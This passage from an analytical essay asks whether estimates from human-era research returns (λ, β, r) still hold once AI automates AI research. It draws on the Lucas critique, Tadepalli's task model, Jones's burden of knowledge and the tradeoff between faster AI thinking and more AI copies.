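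The trend in efficiency is like the relation between the pedal and the car's speed, because both depend on the whole system. Haavelmo pointed out that when one equation in a system changes, results derived from the whole system generally stop holding, but the remaining equations are unaffected. Automation replaces the equation for research effort with R = cA, in which effort depends on the software itself. Extending the past trend would therefore probably give a wrong forecast even if λ and β stayed the same.

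Forecasters who carry over λ and β avoid this mistake by replacing the equation for research effort and keeping the idea production function. This is the right procedure unless changing the researchers also changes the idea production function, in which case the critique applies to their forecasts.

### What λ, β and r may contain

Some of the loss that λ measures comes from how people organise their work. Competing companies keep their results secret, so several teams may run the same failed experiment. Thousands of AI copies inside one company could share one record of failed experiments, which would raise λ. But copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas. GPT-5.5 mostly recombined the same few settings in METR's speedrun test. If a million copies behaved like that, λ could be much lower than it is for people.

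Another part of λ comes from sharing equipment. Human and AI researchers both have to wait for machines, so this part would probably remain after automation. It could get worse if the number of AI researchers grew much faster than the compute for experiments.

An estimate based on headcount also reflects the way companies hire. If the best people join first, so that each doubling of staff lowers average ability by, say, 10%, then doubling the headcount increases effective effort only 1.8-fold, or by about 0.85 of a doubling. Copies of a model are all equally able, so doubling their number does not lower average ability. A headcount estimate of 0.9 for r would therefore correspond to about 1.06 for the copies, which is above the threshold.

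β seems more likely to survive because part of it comes from the problem itself. But people also choose the order in which they tackle problems, and they tend to start with what looks easy to them. β then partly measures how quickly the human list of easy ideas runs out. An AI with different strengths might start with ideas that people had skipped, and find them getting harder at a different rate. Growing compute may also have kept β low by making new methods worth trying, and that help would stop if compute stopped growing.

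A change in λ or β affects r, unless both change and the effects cancel. The ratio of growth rates is the least autonomous estimate, because it also requires both rates to be constant. Progress in chess was slowing, so the ratio overstated r there.

### Where the comparison with Lucas is inexact

The sellers in Lucas's example are the same people before and after the policy changes, and they adjust to the new policy. When research is automated, AI systems take over from human researchers, and these systems could differ from people even if nobody adjusted to anything.

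The critique is less informative about AI than it was about inflation, because Lucas had a theory of how people form expectations. He could therefore predict that the extra output would vanish once people expected 6% inflation. No comparable theory predicts λ for a million copies of a language model. The critique gives a reason to doubt the value estimated from human researchers, but it doesn't indicate whether the value for AI would be higher or lower.

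Lucas also distinguished between these two kinds of change. He wrote in a footnote that parameters can drift for reasons other than people's adjustments, such as new technology changing production functions, which show how much output a given set of inputs produces. He thought a random walk probably described those shifts well. The idea production function is one such function, and AI is a new technology for producing ideas, so Haavelmo's broader concept of autonomy fits the case better than Lucas's argument about expectations.

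As Rudebusch (2002) describes in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, economists responded to Lucas by building models on "deep" parameters of taste and technology, which they expected to remain the same under any policy. A defender of the human-era estimates could argue that λ and β are deep parameters because they describe a technology for producing ideas. But human workers are part of the technology that was estimated, so the estimates may hold when a company changes how many people it hires but not when it stops employing people altogether.

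Lucas's own mechanism would still apply to the people who run AI companies. If thinking became cheap and experiments stayed expensive, managers would probably ask for much more analysis before each experiment. If a small lead became more valuable, they might publish less, and rivals would duplicate more of each other's work. Either decision could change λ while humans still did much of the research.

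### From fixed parameters to deeper ones

Lucas's remedy was to estimate how the parameters depend on policy instead of treating them as fixed. This requires data from several policies, and it works best when people understood the policy they were under. For AI research, the equivalent would be estimating how λ and β change with the share of the work that AI does. Until recently that share was close to zero, so there is little variation to learn from.

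Cunningham and colleagues avoid assuming that the exponents are constant. They write the condition for acceleration in terms of how strongly each quantity responds to the others at a given moment:

(1 − β) + (response of progress to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

With β at 0.45, for example, the product of the two responses has to exceed 0.45. A company could measure these responses now and update the measurements as AI takes over more of the research. Lucas's forecasters kept their models on track in a similar way, and this approach has the same weakness, because current values can show whether progress is accelerating now but not whether the acceleration will last. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this and cite ample evidence that the return from AI capability to research productivity has been rising.

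The alternative is to model the structural elasticities underlying a system, as Tadepalli does. He describes Cunningham and colleagues as measuring reduced-form elasticities, which summarise the whole system. He accepts that his approach needs more assumptions, but argues that it makes better use of historical data.

His model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. As AI technology improves, two things happen:

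- AI becomes more efficient, meaning that a unit of compute gets more done on the tasks AI can do. A 1% improvement in the technology raises this output by η%.
- AI becomes more capable, meaning that it can do a larger share of the tasks. A 1% improvement shrinks the share that only people can do by μ%.

The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing too little of another. A number σ between zero and one measures how easily one task can make up for another. With the number of people and the amount of compute fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

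λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition requires the supply of AI labour to grow fast enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The second requires the tasks that only people can do to disappear fast enough. If L is the research people could do without AI and α is the share of tasks AI can do, then even unlimited compute could raise research capacity only to

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

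With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, an AI that could do half the tasks would raise research capacity at most about sixfold, and one that could do nine tenths would raise it at most about 370-fold. Better efficiency moves research closer to the limit and better capability raises the limit, so neither can make up for a lack of the other.

Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives two measures of returns, and both must exceed one. Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07 by dividing the growth of efficiency, 0.92 a year in logarithms, by the growth of research staff, 0.86 a year.

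The capability returns take more steps to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

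Both conditions hold at these central values, though the efficiency condition barely does. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and he says such noisy data, "drawn from historical rather than current AI development", cannot support a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

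### Whether the deeper quantities are more stable

Tadepalli's model does make one part of the change explicit, by treating the share of tasks that AI can do as a separate variable. In the simpler equation, the effect of a partly automated workforce is included in R. Tadepalli's forecast can therefore change as automation spreads while the parameters stay fixed. In Haavelmo's terms, the model has more autonomy with respect to gradual automation.

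But both conditions depend on λ and β, which were estimated from human research. Tadepalli's estimation method assumes balanced growth over a period when AI supplied only a small share of research input. His efficiency returns are therefore the usual ratio of growth rates, calculated with different data. If λ were 20% lower for AI researchers and β were the same, the efficiency returns would fall to 0.86 and the capability returns to 2.76. The efficiency condition would fail if λ were just 7% lower.

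There is also little evidence for the new parameters. Tadepalli writes that no estimate of σ exists for AI and human research labour, so he borrows a value from Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. The estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the remaining work depends on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than one hour lowers it to about 30%. With only that change, the capability returns would still be about 1.4. Setting only σ to zero, which means that no task could make up for another, would give about 1.35. Making both changes would give about 0.5.

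The model also assumes that η and μ are the same at every level of technology, so a 1% improvement in AI always removes the same percentage of the human-only tasks, even if the last tasks are quite unlike the first. This is a strong assumption because the tasks AI has learned so far may have been the easiest to automate. The assumption also keeps the human-only share above zero forever, and Tadepalli says the model is not suited to research that AI has fully automated. The model is therefore more useful for studying the transition than for estimating r once AI does all the research.

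Deeper parameters are not necessarily more stable. Haavelmo noted that economists can always, in principle, derive one set of relations from a more basic one. A more detailed model is still useful because it shows which assumptions would have to fail for its forecast to be wrong. Someone who doubts Tadepalli's forecast, for example, can check whether the hardest tasks are being automated as fast as the earlier ones were, whereas the only objection they could make to a bare r of 1.07 is that it might change.

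### How often the critique has mattered in practice

Economists have accepted the logic of the Lucas critique but have found few cases of it. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected all the articles in a large index of social science journals that cited Lucas's paper, and found virtually no empirical evidence confirming the critique. They also tested and rejected it for the demand for money in Britain, and they report that many other studies rejected it for other economic relations.

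Rudebusch tried to explain how the logic could be right yet make so little difference. He simulated an economy in which people anticipate policy, so the critique applied by design. The central bank followed one rule for 120 quarters and another for the next 120, with both based on real changes in American policy. In one pair of rules, the response of interest rates to inflation roughly doubled. Rudebusch then fitted a simple model of the kind Lucas had criticised, which contained only past values, and tested whether its parameters had changed.

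The test usually missed the change. With its false-alarm rate set at 5%, it detected a break in only 6% of the simulated histories in the typical case and 16% in the most favourable case. The parameters had changed, but by too little to make much difference to the model's forecasts. Rudebusch suggests that such stability could arise because the change in policy is small or because the parameters respond only weakly to it. His result was especially sensitive to the assumption about how strongly the economy reacts to interest rates.

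Other studies have found clear shifts. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith examined more than a century of British data and almost a century of American data, and found that the parameters of their wage equations changed considerably when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two main shifts came when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the late 1960s.

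A single change can also affect one relation and not another. The American central bank changed its policy sharply in October 1979 to bring inflation down. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Automation could likewise change λ but not β, or β but not λ, so evidence that one had stayed the same would not be enough to show that the other had too.

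These results offer some reassurance to forecasters who use human-era estimates, since a relation can survive a change that in theory should break it. But Rudebusch's two reasons do not apply equally well to AI. Replacing nearly all human researchers is a much larger change than adjusting how a central bank sets interest rates, and is arguably more like abandoning the gold standard. The other reason would apply if λ and β respond only weakly to who does the research, but the human-era data contain almost no information about that.

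Small parameter changes also matter more here than in Rudebusch's model. His simulated shifts hardly altered the model's predictions, but several estimates of r are so close to one that a 10% shift could turn a forecast of accelerating progress into one of slowing progress. The two forecasts would be similar for the first few doublings and then diverge. Such a shift would also be hard to detect early. Rudebusch's test used the exact date of the policy change and 240 quarters of data, and it still missed most of the breaks.

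## Whether ideas get harder to find for AI researchers or only for human ones

Whether β would change when AI takes over the research depends on why ideas get harder to find. The next improvement may take longer because earlier researchers have already made the easy ones, which would slow an AI system too. But it may take longer because newcomers have more to learn first, or because a growing field has hired people it would once have turned away. An AI system might avoid both problems.

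Forecasts of automated research usually attribute all of β to the problems getting harder. Ord (2026), for instance, calls it the fishing-out effect in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a term that likens ideas to fish in a pond. Data from human research can't confirm this interpretation, because a fitted β includes everything that slowed research as efficiency rose.

| Cause of rising difficulty | Lies in | For an AI researcher |
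|---|---|---|
| Others have already made the easy improvements | the problems | the same |
| Software gets closer to its limits | the problems | the same |
| New ideas need larger experiments to test | the problems | the same, unless better judgement saves experiments |
| Newcomers study longer before they contribute | people | mostly absent, since a lab can copy a trained model |
| Each researcher masters a smaller part of the field | people | weaker |
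| A growing field hires less able people | people | absent among copies of one model |

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, starts from the fact that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. (He is not the Charles Jones who introduced the idea production function.) People can hand a machine to the next generation, but each generation has to learn what the last one knew, and people learn at a limited speed. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must either study for longer or specialize in a smaller part of the field.

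His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, so the invention needed all three.

Jones looked for the same pattern in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so he matched names and postcodes to public records and found birth dates for about 56,000 people. He found three trends:

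- Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- Specialisation rose by about 6% per decade, measured by how rarely inventors who worked alone changed field between patents.
- The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors over the whole period.

Teams grew in all 36 technological categories he examined, and inventors became less likely to change field in 34 of them. The age trend is the least certain of the three because the inventors with known birth dates were not a random sample.

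He also compared fields that require different amounts of knowledge, which he measured by counting the patents that each patent cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents that built on more earlier work had larger teams, and their inventors changed field less often. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, and amusement device patents had 1.41. But inventors' age at their first patent was about 29 in nearly every field, from furniture to information storage.

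Jones explains this with career choices. People avoid a field that demands extra years of study unless it also pays more, so the length of education evens out across fields. People in fields with more to learn specialise more narrowly instead of studying for longer. The number of years that AI researchers spend in training would therefore be a poor measure of the burden of knowledge in AI.

A simplified version of his model shows why growth data can't separate this burden from the using up of easy ideas. Suppose that, because of the problems alone, the growth rate produced by a given effort falls in proportion to A^(−f). Suppose also that this growth rate rises with the breadth of each researcher's knowledge, b, in proportion to b^p, because someone who knows more has more ideas to combine. If the amount there is to know grows in proportion to A^d and each person can learn only a fixed amount,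 b shrinks in proportion to A^(−d). The growth rate from a given effort then falls in proportion to

A^(−f) · A^(−pd) = A^(−(f + pd))

so β = f + pd. Anyone who has data only on effort and efficiency can estimate the sum but not its parts. (In the full model people also study for longer, which preserves some breadth but costs them working years.) Jones accepts either reading of his result: the burden may be the reason ideas seem fished out, or it may be an extra drag on top of a real shortage.

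The lost working years may be valuable. A companion paper, *Age and Great Invention* (Jones 2008), reports that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors have become especially unproductive when young and have not made up for it after middle age. The loss to research is greatest if raw ability peaks early in life.

### How much of the decline comes from weaker recruits

The patent trends show researchers' careers changing as the burden would predict, but they don't measure how much of β comes from people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) directly estimate one of the human causes, the declining ability of recruits. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, they calculate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

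Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. People who left research had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Researchers' earnings also became more unequal as the share of workers with a college degree rose from about 10% to 37%. Ekerdt and Wu take this as a sign that colleges, and then research, were drawing in people with a wider range of ability. They attribute almost all of the decline to the expansion of college education.

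A 49% fall in average researcher ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. The number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year, so effective research effort grew by only about 1.4%. If λ is one and productivity grows by 1.5% a year, correcting for the fall in ability lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93 and raises r from 0.58 to 1.08. On these figures, weaker recruits account for 46% of what had looked like ideas getting harder to find.

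This estimate assumes that the whole rise in earnings inequality came from a wider range of ability. If pay spread out for other reasons, the true decline could be larger or smaller. Ekerdt and Wu also cite supporting evidence from a Danish study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, in which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after a 2002 policy change expanded enrolment.

In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate the decline at 53% between 1960 and 2021. They also report that American scientists and engineers in a cohort surveyed from 1997 had lower and more varied scores on a standard aptitude test than those in a cohort surveyed from 1979, while other workers' scores did not shift this way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent.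 But Ekerdt and Wu concede that the burden of knowledge could explain part of this, because newer inventors may gain less from each year of experience. This makes it hard to separate even the two human causes from each other.

Average researcher ability stops falling once research stops taking a growing share of workers, but the burden of knowledge keeps growing as knowledge accumulates. A β estimated while that share was growing could therefore be too high for later years, even for human researchers.

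### What an AI researcher would escape

AI would change the economics of education. A lab pays to train a model once and can then make copies that all have the same knowledge and ability. That knowledge also isn't lost to retirement. In Jones's terms, a trained model is closer to a machine that people can hand over than to a human mind, which has to learn from scratch.

An AI researcher can also combine ideas from distant parts of a field. Suppose a field has 1,000 known results and divides them equally among ten specialists. Each specialist can consider 4,950 pairs of results, or 49,500 for all ten. One researcher who knows everything can consider 499,500. The specialists can recover some of the missing pairs by working together, but only if they realise which colleague to ask. (Most pairs are worthless, of course, and someone still has to test the promising ones.)

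A model's knowledge is still limited by its training data, which may leave out recent work, other companies' unpublished results and much of what engineers learn from failed experiments. These gaps don't grow simply because the published literature does, so they hold AI researchers back less than the growing literature holds back human ones.

If λ is 0.6 and r is 0.83, the value for chess, then β is 0.72. If a fifth of β came from human limits that AI lacks, β would fall to 0.58 and r would rise to 1.04, just above the threshold. The fifth is only an illustration, and nobody has measured this share for AI research.

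| Share of β due to human limits that AI lacks | β for AI | r for AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| 46%, as for recruits in the US economy | 0.39 | 1.54 |

In general, AI's r is the human r divided by the share of β that still applies to AI, so r in this example would exceed one if more than 17% of β applied only to humans. At 20%, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by only 1.5%. But because progress no longer slows, a thousandfold improvement takes about six years instead of ten if efficiency at first triples each year.

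### Whether AI research is old enough for a heavy burden

The 46% share from the US economy would be a poor guess for AI software, because AI software improves much faster. A human cause's contribution to β is the rate at which it slows research divided by the rate at which the technology improves. In the American data, declining ability slowed research by about 1.2% a year while productivity grew by 1.5%, so it contributed about 0.8 of the β of 1.72. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a logarithmic growth rate of 110%, so the same 1.2% a year would add only about 0.01 to β.

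For human limits to account for a fifth of AI's β, they would have to cut the progress from a given effort by about 15% every year, or roughly fivefold over a decade. The burden of knowledge seems to grow far too slowly for that. Losing 0.66 years per decade from a 30-year career shortens it by only about 2%, and a 6% rise in specialisation over the same period is also small.

Knowledge may accumulate faster in AI than in the fields Jones studied, but AI research is young. The Transformer dates from 2017, and most methods behind current language models are less than 15 years old. Jones's model also assumes that old ideas stay in use. In AI, a new method often replaces an old one, so newcomers can skip much of the older work.

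Weaker recruits could matter more, because AI companies have grown so quickly. If staff grows 2.3-fold a year and each doubling lowers average ability by 10%, progress from a given number of people falls by about 7% a year with λ at 0.6. That is roughly half of what the assumed fifth requires. In the American data, ability fell by about 27% per doubling, which would be enough to account for more than the fifth by itself. But that decline came mostly from the expansion of college education, and an AI company that attracts strong physicists and mathematicians might not lower its standards.

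The human share of β in AI could be close to zero or well above a fifth, and most of it would probably come from hiring. This share also depends on how an estimate measures effort. A β based on headcount includes any decline in the quality of recruits, while one based on the number of experiments includes it only if weaker recruits propose worse experiments.

### Difficulties that AI may add

Copying frees AI researchers from the burden of knowledge, but it could also make them duplicate each other's work. In Jones's model, an inventor has fewer new ideas when more people choose the same specialty. Human researchers choose different specialties partly because none of them can learn everything. Copies of one model have the same knowledge, so they choose the same specialty unless a lab makes them different.

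Suppose a model has 1,000 possible ideas for a problem and each copy independently proposes one at random. A thousand copies would produce about 632 different ideas, and 2,000 copies about 865. Adding 1% more copies yields about 0.6% more different ideas when there are 1,000 copies, but only about 0.3% more when there are 2,000. λ therefore falls as the number of copies grows, and it falls sooner if the model is much more likely to propose some ideas than others.

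Human researchers duplicate work too. Erdil and colleagues cite Sequeira and Neves's review of published estimates, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. A lab could reduce duplication among AI copies by giving them a shared list of attempted ideas, assigning them different parts of the literature or mixing models from different developers. But in the example above, where β is 0.58, λ would only have to drop from 0.6 to below 0.58 for r to fall below one again.

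AI researchers may also learn less from long projects than people do. A person who spends a year on a project remembers which approaches failed and why, while a model usually has to rely on notes or whatever fits in its context. As a project grows, each new copy of the model has more to read before it can contribute, which is a form of the burden of knowledge. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents abandoned ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments, but a test on two papers can't show whether poor learning was the reason.

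The need to check results also slows research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and least where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. AI research includes both kinds of work. If people have to check the results, the limits on human researchers apply again, because a reviewer must know the field well enough to spot a mistake.

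### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most direct test would give people and AI systems the same program at several stages of its improvement. If the difficulty lies in the problem, the effort needed should rise by the same proportion for both at later stages. Keeping up the pace through an eightfold improvement takes about 12 times the effort if r is 0.83, and about seven times if r is 1.04. A well-run experiment might detect a gap of that size, but in METR's speedrun the models knew later solutions from their training data, and their gains levelled off. Researchers would need an unpublished program and a model that could still make progress at the last stage.

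Jones's measures would show whether a burden is building up among human researchers. No new experiment is needed to find out whether people who research AI now change topic less often, or work in larger teams on papers that build on more earlier work. AI companies could also help reveal any decline in recruits by comparing employees hired in different years after the same time in the job. As with the inventors, later employees might produce less because their problems are harder, so the companies would have to give both groups similar work.

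A lab could train two otherwise similar models, leave part of the research literature out of one model's training data, and compare their progress on the same problems. This experiment, which would be impossible with people, would give an estimate of p, the value of breadth, that can't be obtained from patents. The lab could then compare many copies of one model with an equal number of agents built on different but similarly able models to measure how much progress the copies lose to duplication.

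## What faster thinking adds that more researchers do not

A lab that doubles the efficiency of its AI researchers can run twice as many copies, some of which will duplicate each other's work, or run the same number of copies twice as fast. Companies never had that choice with people, who all think at about the same speed, so they expanded research by hiring. A λ estimated from human research therefore measures the returns to working in parallel. It provides very little information about the returns to serial speed, which is how fast one researcher completes reasoning steps that must be done in order.

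### Ten fast researchers against a hundred slow ones

Someone looking for a fault in a training program makes a guess, tests it and uses the result to make the next guess. If the search takes 40 steps, 40 colleagues can't take one step each, because nobody knows what the second step is until the first is finished. They can try 40 different first guesses, which makes the search faster, but not 40 times faster. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast finishes the whole search in a tenth of the time.

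If every researcher thinks s times as fast, and nothing else in the research takes time, a team does s years of research in one calendar year. For N researchers, compared with one at normal speed,

pace of progress = s · N^λ

With λ at 0.5, a hundred researchers at normal speed make progress 10 times as fast as one. Ten researchers at ten times the speed do the same amount of thinking per day, but make progress about 32 times as fast as one researcher at normal speed (10 × 10^0.5).

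Counting effort in researcher-years hides this difference. Davidson (2023), in *Takeoff speeds report*, guesses that by the time AI can do all the research, doubling software efficiency will take about 4 million researcher-years, which would take a lab with 100 million AI researchers less than a month. He leaves out duplication here for simplicity and warns against trusting the exact numbers. The 20,000 people he assumes were working on AI software when he wrote would need 200 years for the same job. A workforce 5,000 times as large would need about 14 months if λ is 0.6, while the same 20,000 researchers thinking 5,000 times as fast would need two weeks if they never had to wait for anything.

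### Waiting for experiments

The fast researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose this waiting takes up half of each project. Thinking ten times as fast shrinks the other half to a twentieth of the original project, so the project takes 55% as long, a speedup of only 1.8 times. The ten fast researchers then reach 5.7 times the pace of one normal researcher, which is less than the hundred slow ones achieve.

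| Share of a project spent waiting | Speed-up from thinking ten times as fast | Pace of ten fast researchers | Pace of a hundred slow ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 32 | 10 |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 17 | 10 |
| 24% | 3.2 times | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 5.7 | 10 |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 3.9 | 10 |

With half of the project spent waiting, even infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed.

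Human researchers' timesheets can make this waiting look unimportant because much of it happens outside working hours. A person who starts a 16-hour experiment on leaving the office and reads the result the next morning loses no working time. An AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast does the day's eight hours of thinking in 48 minutes and then waits 16 hours. Each cycle takes 16.8 hours instead of 24, so the AI completes 43% more cycles in the same time.

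A lab can deal with this waiting in several ways. One is to give each researcher other projects to work on in the meantime. In the example with half the time spent waiting, a normal researcher could keep two projects going and a fast one could keep eleven. If λ applies to projects as it does to people, the ten fast researchers would then make progress 13 times as fast as one normal researcher with two projects, and the hundred normal researchers 10 times as fast. Both teams would have about 100 experiments running at once, so they would need about the same number of machines.

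The lab could also shorten the experiments. When an algorithm needs half the compute to reach a given result, the same chips can produce that result in half the time. If experiments took less than about a third as long, the ten fast researchers would overtake the hundred slow ones even without filling the gaps. But labs have tended to use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to finish sooner, and an experiment on a better model may take as long as before.

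Davidson and Houlden work through this choice for the training of each new generation of AI researchers. They assume that each time software progress doubles in speed, training runs must take half as long, and that the lab uses one doubling of efficiency to shorten them. In their rough median case, the pace of progress then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of every five. This adjustment moved their headline probabilities by no more than two percentage points. The approach works only if labs can keep shortening training runs, and a lab that halves the compute for a run still gives up the better model it could have trained with the full amount.

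### Estimates of λ on its own

How attractive speed is compared with extra copies depends on λ, and published values of λ vary widely. The estimate from the chess record is 0.39, while Chan and colleagues used an average of 1.40. Davidson and Houlden say they are not aware of good evidence for their value of 0.6. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues, who had assumed it. Erdil and colleagues suggest that the strong diminishing returns in Sequeira and Neves's review may reflect how hard it is to split research between people.

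Rising salaries also distort estimates based on spending. When a field grows quickly, pay goes up, so a doubled budget buys less than twice as many researchers. The shortfall looks like duplication in the data even if nobody repeated anyone's work.

Forecasters have had a reason not to worry much about λ. Davidson's 2023 report argues in a footnote that allowing for duplication would not change whether software progress accelerates, because the historical data fix the ratio of λ to β. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reducing λ from 1 to 0.75 lowers β for the US economy from 3.1 to 2.4, so their ratio, r, only falls from 0.32 to 0.31.

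λ still affects the dates. The online version of Davidson's model used a value of 0.7, and a LessWrong discussion, *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, compared that setting with 0.1. The change mattered least under the aggressive settings, which reached full automation in 2027 with λ at 0.7, and most under the conservative ones. Under Davidson's best-guess settings, full automation came in 2040.

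Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat speed and numbers separately, at least at the start. In their scenario of 30 copies per person, each thinking 30 times as fast, the extra copies make progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. The extra speed multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5, which gives their 15-fold jump. Only the exponent for copies includes λ. The same 900-fold increase in labour would produce a jump of about 8-fold if it came entirely from copies and 30-fold if it came entirely from speed.

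After the jump, however, their simulation measures every improvement in equivalent copies, even though by their own exponents doubling speed is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies. Their increase in r for improvements made after the main training allows for faster thinking, but it also covers other gains. Tadepalli's model raises all research effort to the power λ, so an AI that thinks twice as fast counts the same as two AIs.

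### What speed does to r

Davidson's argument that λ cancels out holds as long as AI adds research effort in the way that hiring did. Suppose instead that a lab turned every improvement in efficiency into speed and kept the number of AI researchers fixed. Then s grows in proportion to A, and

g_A = δ · N^λ · A^(1−β)

Faster thinking raises the exponent on A from λ − β, its value with extra copies, to 1 − β. The exponent on effort rises from λ to one, while β stays the same because fast researchers face the same remaining problems as slow ones. Progress therefore accelerates if 1/β is above one, even if λ/β is below one.

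The table applies this to an r of 0.83, the value for chess. A low λ makes speed more valuable, because fitting the same history then requires a low β. The last column gives the share of each improvement (in doublings) that a lab would have to turn into speed rather than copies to keep progress from slowing down.

| λ | β that gives an r of 0.83 | Returns if every improvement goes into speed | Share that has to go into speed |
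|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 82% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.83 | no share is enough |

With λ at 0.6, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by 21% if a lab used all of the gain to run its AI researchers faster, but would lower it by 8% if the lab used all of it to run more copies. A forecaster who applied the human-era r to the lab that chose speed would predict slowing growth when growth would in fact speed up, even if their values for λ and β were exactly right.

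This result is much weaker when researchers have to wait for experiments of fixed length. A 1% gain in thinking speed then raises the pace of progress by only 1% times the share of project time spent thinking. If that share starts at one half, the exponent on speed is 0.5, and a lab with λ at 0.6 would do better to run more copies. After a tenfold gain in speed, thinking takes up only 9% of each project, and the exponent drops to 0.09. The exponent stays near one only if experiments get shorter at about the same rate as thinking gets faster.

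Records of human research could help measure this share. When a field gets faster equipment, the same researchers see their results sooner. If halving the length of experiments made those researchers progress a third faster, waiting for experiments must have taken up half of each project. Deadlines are harder to interpret, because people who are short of time also work longer hours and drop parts of the project. The human-era estimates of r don't isolate periods of new equipment or tight deadlines.

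### How much speed a lab can buy

Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours suggests that current models work at roughly 17 tokens, or 13 words, a second if a run takes the full eight hours. That is about five times as fast as people talk, but the speedup in research could be smaller or larger. A model may write several pages to reach a conclusion that a person reaches in one silent step, and it may also write working code in a minute that would take a person an afternoon.

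Forecasts of automated research use much higher speeds. Davidson and Houlden stipulate a factor of 30 as part of their scenario. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use 50, which they take from an earlier forecast and find plausible. Of that 50, a factor of three comes from working around the clock. The remaining factor of about 17 includes better coordination and handing some tasks to weaker, faster models, as well as faster thinking.

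Faster copies also use chips less efficiently. A chip does more total work when it serves many copies at once, but each copy then gets its answers more slowly. Greenblatt and Lifland leave this out and assume that the compute needed rises in proportion to speed, so that an AI researcher at human speed needs a fifth of an H100 (an AI chip made by Nvidia) and one at 50 times human speed needs about ten. Under that assumption, with λ at 0.6 and no waiting, a lab that replaced 50 human-speed copies with one running 50 times as fast would make progress 4.8 times as fast.

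Doubling the speed of every copy is worthwhile for the lab as long as it multiplies the number of chips per copy by less than 2^(1/λ), which is about 3.2 if λ is 0.6 and about 10 if λ is 0.3. Time spent waiting lowers this limit. Speed also has a physical limit, beyond which adding chips won't make a single copy any faster.

Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a million-fold increase in effective training compute might give a lab 1,000 times as many copies, each much more capable and thinking four times as fast. Leaving ability aside, speed makes up about 17% of that gain, measured in doublings, and the number of copies makes up the rest. With λ at 0.6, this falls short of the 31% in the table and would raise returns of 0.83 only to about 0.92. But the lab partly decides the split, and it could run fewer copies faster if it found speed more useful.

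### The company whose staff think slowly

Nobody has run a research lab at 50 times human speed, so Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much a lab would lose if its staff had far less time to think. They imagine three companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
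| Quality of staff | nobody above the present median | as at a leading AI company | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical lab whose AI researchers do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most about a tenth of the time. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so he expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be severely hampered but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why the present speed of human thought is special.

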